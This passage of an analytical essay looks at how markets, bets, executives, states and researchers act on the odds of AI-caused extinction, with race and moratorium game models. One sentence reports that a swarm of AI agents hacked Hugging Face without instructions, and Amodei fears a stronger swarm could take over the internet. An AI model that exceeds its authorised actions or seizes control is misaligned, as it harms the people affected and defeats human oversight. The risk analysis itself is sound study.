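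The risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable because only survivors can collect. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the ratios fall to 13.8 and 10.6, and the premium on AI shares shrinks from about 40% to 30%.

These ratios come from a model whose inputs were chosen to look reasonable, not from measurements of real shares. Doubling the yearly chance of a singularity to 1% raises them to 26.5 and 13.3. Investors who expect AI companies to make large profits would also pay high prices, so high AI share prices could reflect hope for those profits, fear of a singularity, or both.

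### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who won an ordinary bet on extinction could not collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes an alternative that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, in which the optimist pays first. The pessimist enjoys the money and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, even if AI has taken over everything else.

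Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of doom, since Yudkowsky would then expect to repay $100. But Caplan could have invested the money. At a real return of 2%, $100 grows to $129 in 13 years, so he needs about a 65% chance of receiving the $200 to break even, which means a chance of doom of about 35%. At 5.5%, his $100 would have doubled anyway, and he described the deal as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level.

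The terms of the bet do not reveal Yudkowsky's credence. The economist Scott Sumner commented that the bet was just a loan. Someone who would otherwise borrow at a real rate of 10% should accept Caplan's offer even if they are sure the world will survive, because repaying $200 is cheaper than repaying $345. Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world.

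Caplan announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on the same 2030 date as in the first bet. Assuming a 3% real return over the wait of less than four years, he breaks even if the probability of the world ending by then is about 44%.

Caplan added that he had never met anyone who expected AI doom and was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because a 10% chance of extinction over ten years justifies paying only about one extra percentage point of interest a year, and ordinary borrowers usually pay more than that above the government's rate. Someone who borrowed on that forecast would also have a 90% chance of surviving and having to deal with the debt.

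### When nobody can collect

A contract that paid $1 if humanity died out would be worthless to its buyer, no matter how likely extinction was. A contract that paid $1 in 2050 if humanity survived would cost about the same as any other safe promise of $1 in 2050, because both would pay whenever there was someone alive to spend the money.

Andrews and Farboodi give a general version of this point. When two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about futures in which money still has value. Suppose investors come to see a 20% chance that everyone will die before 2050, and the danger is the same however the economy develops. Every asset that pays out in 2050 loses a fifth of its value, so the ratios between their prices do not change. In Chen's model, the risk of extinction changes the price of AI shares relative to other shares only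 because extinction removes some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid best.

Interest rates avoid this problem because they compare money now with money later. But they also respond to expected abundance, government debt and central banks, and investors have little incentive to correct them for extinction risk. Someone who bets on rising rates because they expect extinction soon profits only if other investors come to agree in time. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this may never happen if the catastrophe is sudden. Borrowing early could still benefit the person, but few lenders offer individuals large loans at the government's rate.

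Bets work better on outcomes that leave someone alive to collect. One commenter on Caplan's 2017 post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone builds a misaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Caplan has also made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky will win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether that has happened, so he has to survive the change for Karnofsky to win.

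## How companies, states and researchers act on the odds

Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky, Colbourn and Karnofsky were for a few thousand dollars at most. People who run or work for AI companies have staked fortunes and careers on how AI turns out, so their choices may reveal more about what they believe. Some of them have also estimated the risk.

### Estimates from well-known figures

| Person | Date | Event | Estimate |
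|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | Before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | Before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | As high as 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
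| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

Axios reports Hinton's earlier range and Musk's figure without a time span for either. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei gave his 25% on stage after an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. His figure is for things going really badly, which could happen without human extinction, so he may think extinction less likely than Hubinger does, although his number is higher.

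In his September interview, Hinton was responding to a figure a BBC journalist had put to him. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but also that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### A resignation and a public alarm

The journalist's figure came from an argument that began on 8 September 2026. That day, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven social media posts. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

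Coxon thought many OpenAI employees had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's employees had, but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, which he called a "hubristic gamble". He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

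Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, attributes the difference to the senior colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. That is plausible, since earlier warnings had much the same content. Recent news may also have contributed, because the public had just learned that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a popular AI platform, without instructions to do so.

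Axios wrote that Hubinger's figure sounded to many people like a warning from Boeing's head of safety about its next aircraft. The writer Cal Newport treated the estimate as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

The aircraft comparison is fair about the size of the risk. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which would roughly double the yearly risk of death that Jones assumed for an average person. But Boeing could remove the danger by grounding its aircraft, while Anthropic could not remove the whole risk by stopping, because Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer.

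### Why company leaders keep building

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress but not a halt. In it, he argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For Amodei, as in Bostrom's model, delay therefore means that some people die whom faster progress would have saved.

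He also argues that if companies like his did not build AI, authoritarian governments might. In the CNN interview, he said that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge and make things very likely to go wrong, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*.

In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, examine them and hold them back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks Anthropic lowers the risk from the whole industry by setting an example that others copy. He asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

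Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

He came to believe that the industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late also assumes that safety work achieves more once models are more capable.

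Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk expected research to continue at the same speed but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withheld them could still use its own AI to build more powerful AI, which was Amodei's first concern.

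### Total risk and the effect of stopping

A company leader can think that the total risk is high and also that it would rise if their company stopped. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The more careful company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other's would have a 20% chance. The total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. The table shows how this risk might change if the careful company stopped.

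| Rival's response | Total risk | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 20% | +5 |
| Takes more time, which lowers its own risk to 12% | 12% | −3 |
| Has a 50% chance of stopping too, and otherwise carries on as before | 10% | −5 |

The careful company therefore can't decide whether to stop from the total risk of 15% alone. Stopping lowers the total risk if there is more than a 25% chance that the rival would stop too. Amodei expects that others would carry on, while Coxon has more hope that companies can slow down together.

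The careful company may also be wrong about how safe it is. If its AI were as dangerous as its rival's, the total risk would be 20% whether it stopped or not, provided the rival carried on as before. If both companies think they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken.

### When rivals accept a bad gamble

Competition can push companies into a gamble that is bad for them, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026, revised from a December 2025 version) suggests that even a worse catastrophe would not deter them. In its model, two rivals are indifferent to risk, the winner gets the whole prize, and a catastrophe harms both equally.

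Let *V* be the value of winning with safe AI, *I* the cost of launching it, *π* the probability that it is safe, and *D* each side's loss in a catastrophe. The expected payoffs are:

- Launching first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival launch: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player launches first or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Launching first is better than coming second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. But launching has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because both sides race there even though launching has a negative expected value.

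Suppose AI has a 90% chance of being safe, launching costs 1 unit, and a catastrophe costs each side 100. Launching first is then better than coming second if the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 12.2. With a prize worth 5, the expected value is −6.5 for launching first and −10 for coming second, so each side tries to launch first. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 1.1 and raises the upper one to 112, so a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the race but makes it a bad gamble for a wider range of prizes.

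A player that believes its rival is less careful has an even stronger reason to hurry. If the rival's AI had only an 80% chance of being safe, coming second would have an expected value of −20, so the player would rather launch first even if the prize were worth nothing. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore race hardest if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan names Amodei as an example, although Amodei denies that his strategy is to outrun less careful companies.

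Tan proposes making the winner share the prize with the loser. In the example with equal safety, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the players to wait as long as a planner who counted both sides' losses. Another proposal is to make companies deposit money that they would forfeit if they launched without a safety certificate. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much.

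The race result depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will launch. In the example, both players would get 0 if neither launched, and a player who launched alone would expect to lose 6.5, so each would prefer to wait if it could be sure the other would too. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could reassure a leader whose rival is far behind, but expects a sprint once both are close to launching.

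### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and causes a catastrophe for both. A pausing state works more slowly but can still win, and its AI carries no risk.

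When two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. Under the paper's main assumptions, a racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time. The total risk is therefore 15% if both race, 12.3% if only one races, and zero if both pause.

Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the rival pauses, then pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

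Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, both pause, regardless of what they expect the other to do. In between, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, either a mutual race or a mutual pause can last, depending on how much the states trust each other. Under the paper's formulas, the thresholds are lower if winning matters less or if speed is a less reliable way to win.

| Assumptions for two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
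|---|---|---|
| Main case | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| A racing state beats a pausing one only 68% of the time | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

Unequal states may make opposite choices. If one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up.

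Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as very harmful. They point to public opinion, to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and to the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence of growing concern, but these steps require governments to give up far less than a pause would. Critics of a ban note that soon after a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan to build it and invest over $53 billion.

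### Why the models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival launches AI that is just as dangerous, so holding back saves nobody. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning with safe AI, and pausing cuts the total risk by 2.7 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves more than 220 million lives in expectation. If the rival has already paused, a second pause removes the remaining 12.3 points.

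The moratorium model probably overstates the benefits of pausing, because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk, that superintelligence still arrives eventually, and that the delay does no harm. In Tan's model, neither player can influence whether the other launches, which probably makes restraint look less useful than it is.

States that agreed to a moratorium might still cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips, calculate when cheating would benefit them. They assign a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, 1.5 to winning a race after cheating, and 0 to both losing and catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Devices that exposed violations quickly would give the other side time to respond and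 keep the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%.

The United States and China have done much less than this. Amodei reports that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China, so that the United States does not lose its lead by slowing down.

### Leaving, staying and joining

Researchers also have to judge what their own choices change. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in overseeing their AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

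Hubinger's estimate is compatible with staying at Anthropic. If the company will carry on without him and has no plan for aligning superintelligence, his leaving would reduce alignment research at a company that needs more of it. The two men also did different jobs. Pretraining makes models more capable, so someone who fears the race has a stronger reason to stop doing it than to stop alignment research. The case for staying is weaker if safety researchers mainly make a company look responsible, which could help it attract staff and investors.

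Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. He expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and thought most people could die as a result. A director can question or oppose a company's plans, which few employees can do. But a single director may not be able to stop a dangerous project, and his presence could reassure people who would otherwise object.

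The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman joined from outside the industry. Gowers says Tsimerman moved because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term. He still thinks their work is worth doing because safety needs all the help it can get.

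### What conduct reveals about belief

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Although he still held OpenAI shares, giving up the Anthropic ones is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his view of the risk is accurate.

The timing of Hubinger's statement is, by itself, weak evidence about his motives. He made it weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some people took it for marketing. A warning that AI could kill everyone may make a company's products seem powerful, but an admission that the company has no plan to prevent this could frighten investors and invite regulation.

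Amodei's concern about AI risk is harder to separate from his commercial interests. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped to turn Americans against data centres. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that rich industries often persuade governments to write rules that suit them, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

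A leading company may benefit if everyone slows down together. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice their commercial advantage, so his support for it is weak evidence of how much he would give up for safety. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators before its rivals had to is somewhat stronger evidence, because the evaluators could expose embarrassing failures.

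Continuing to build AI is not good evidence of disbelief in the risk either. A leader who thinks the risk is negligible will race, but so will a player in Tan's model who thinks the risk is 10% and expects the rival to launch anyway. Spending is also an ambiguous sign of what a company believes. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if he expected human-level AI so soon. A company can expect this and still hold back, because being wrong by a year or two could bankrupt it.

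Selection affects who works at a company, as it affects surveys of safety specialists, so employees are a poor guide to what informed people think. Nearly all of a company's staff could believe its work reduces the risk, even if most people who considered working there thought the opposite and turned the job down or left.

People may also avoid forming a belief that would oblige them to act. Gowers had put off reading about extinction risk partly because he feared it would make him face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. Someone whose salary and shares depend on building AI would have much more to lose by reaching that conclusion than Gowers, who had no career in the field.
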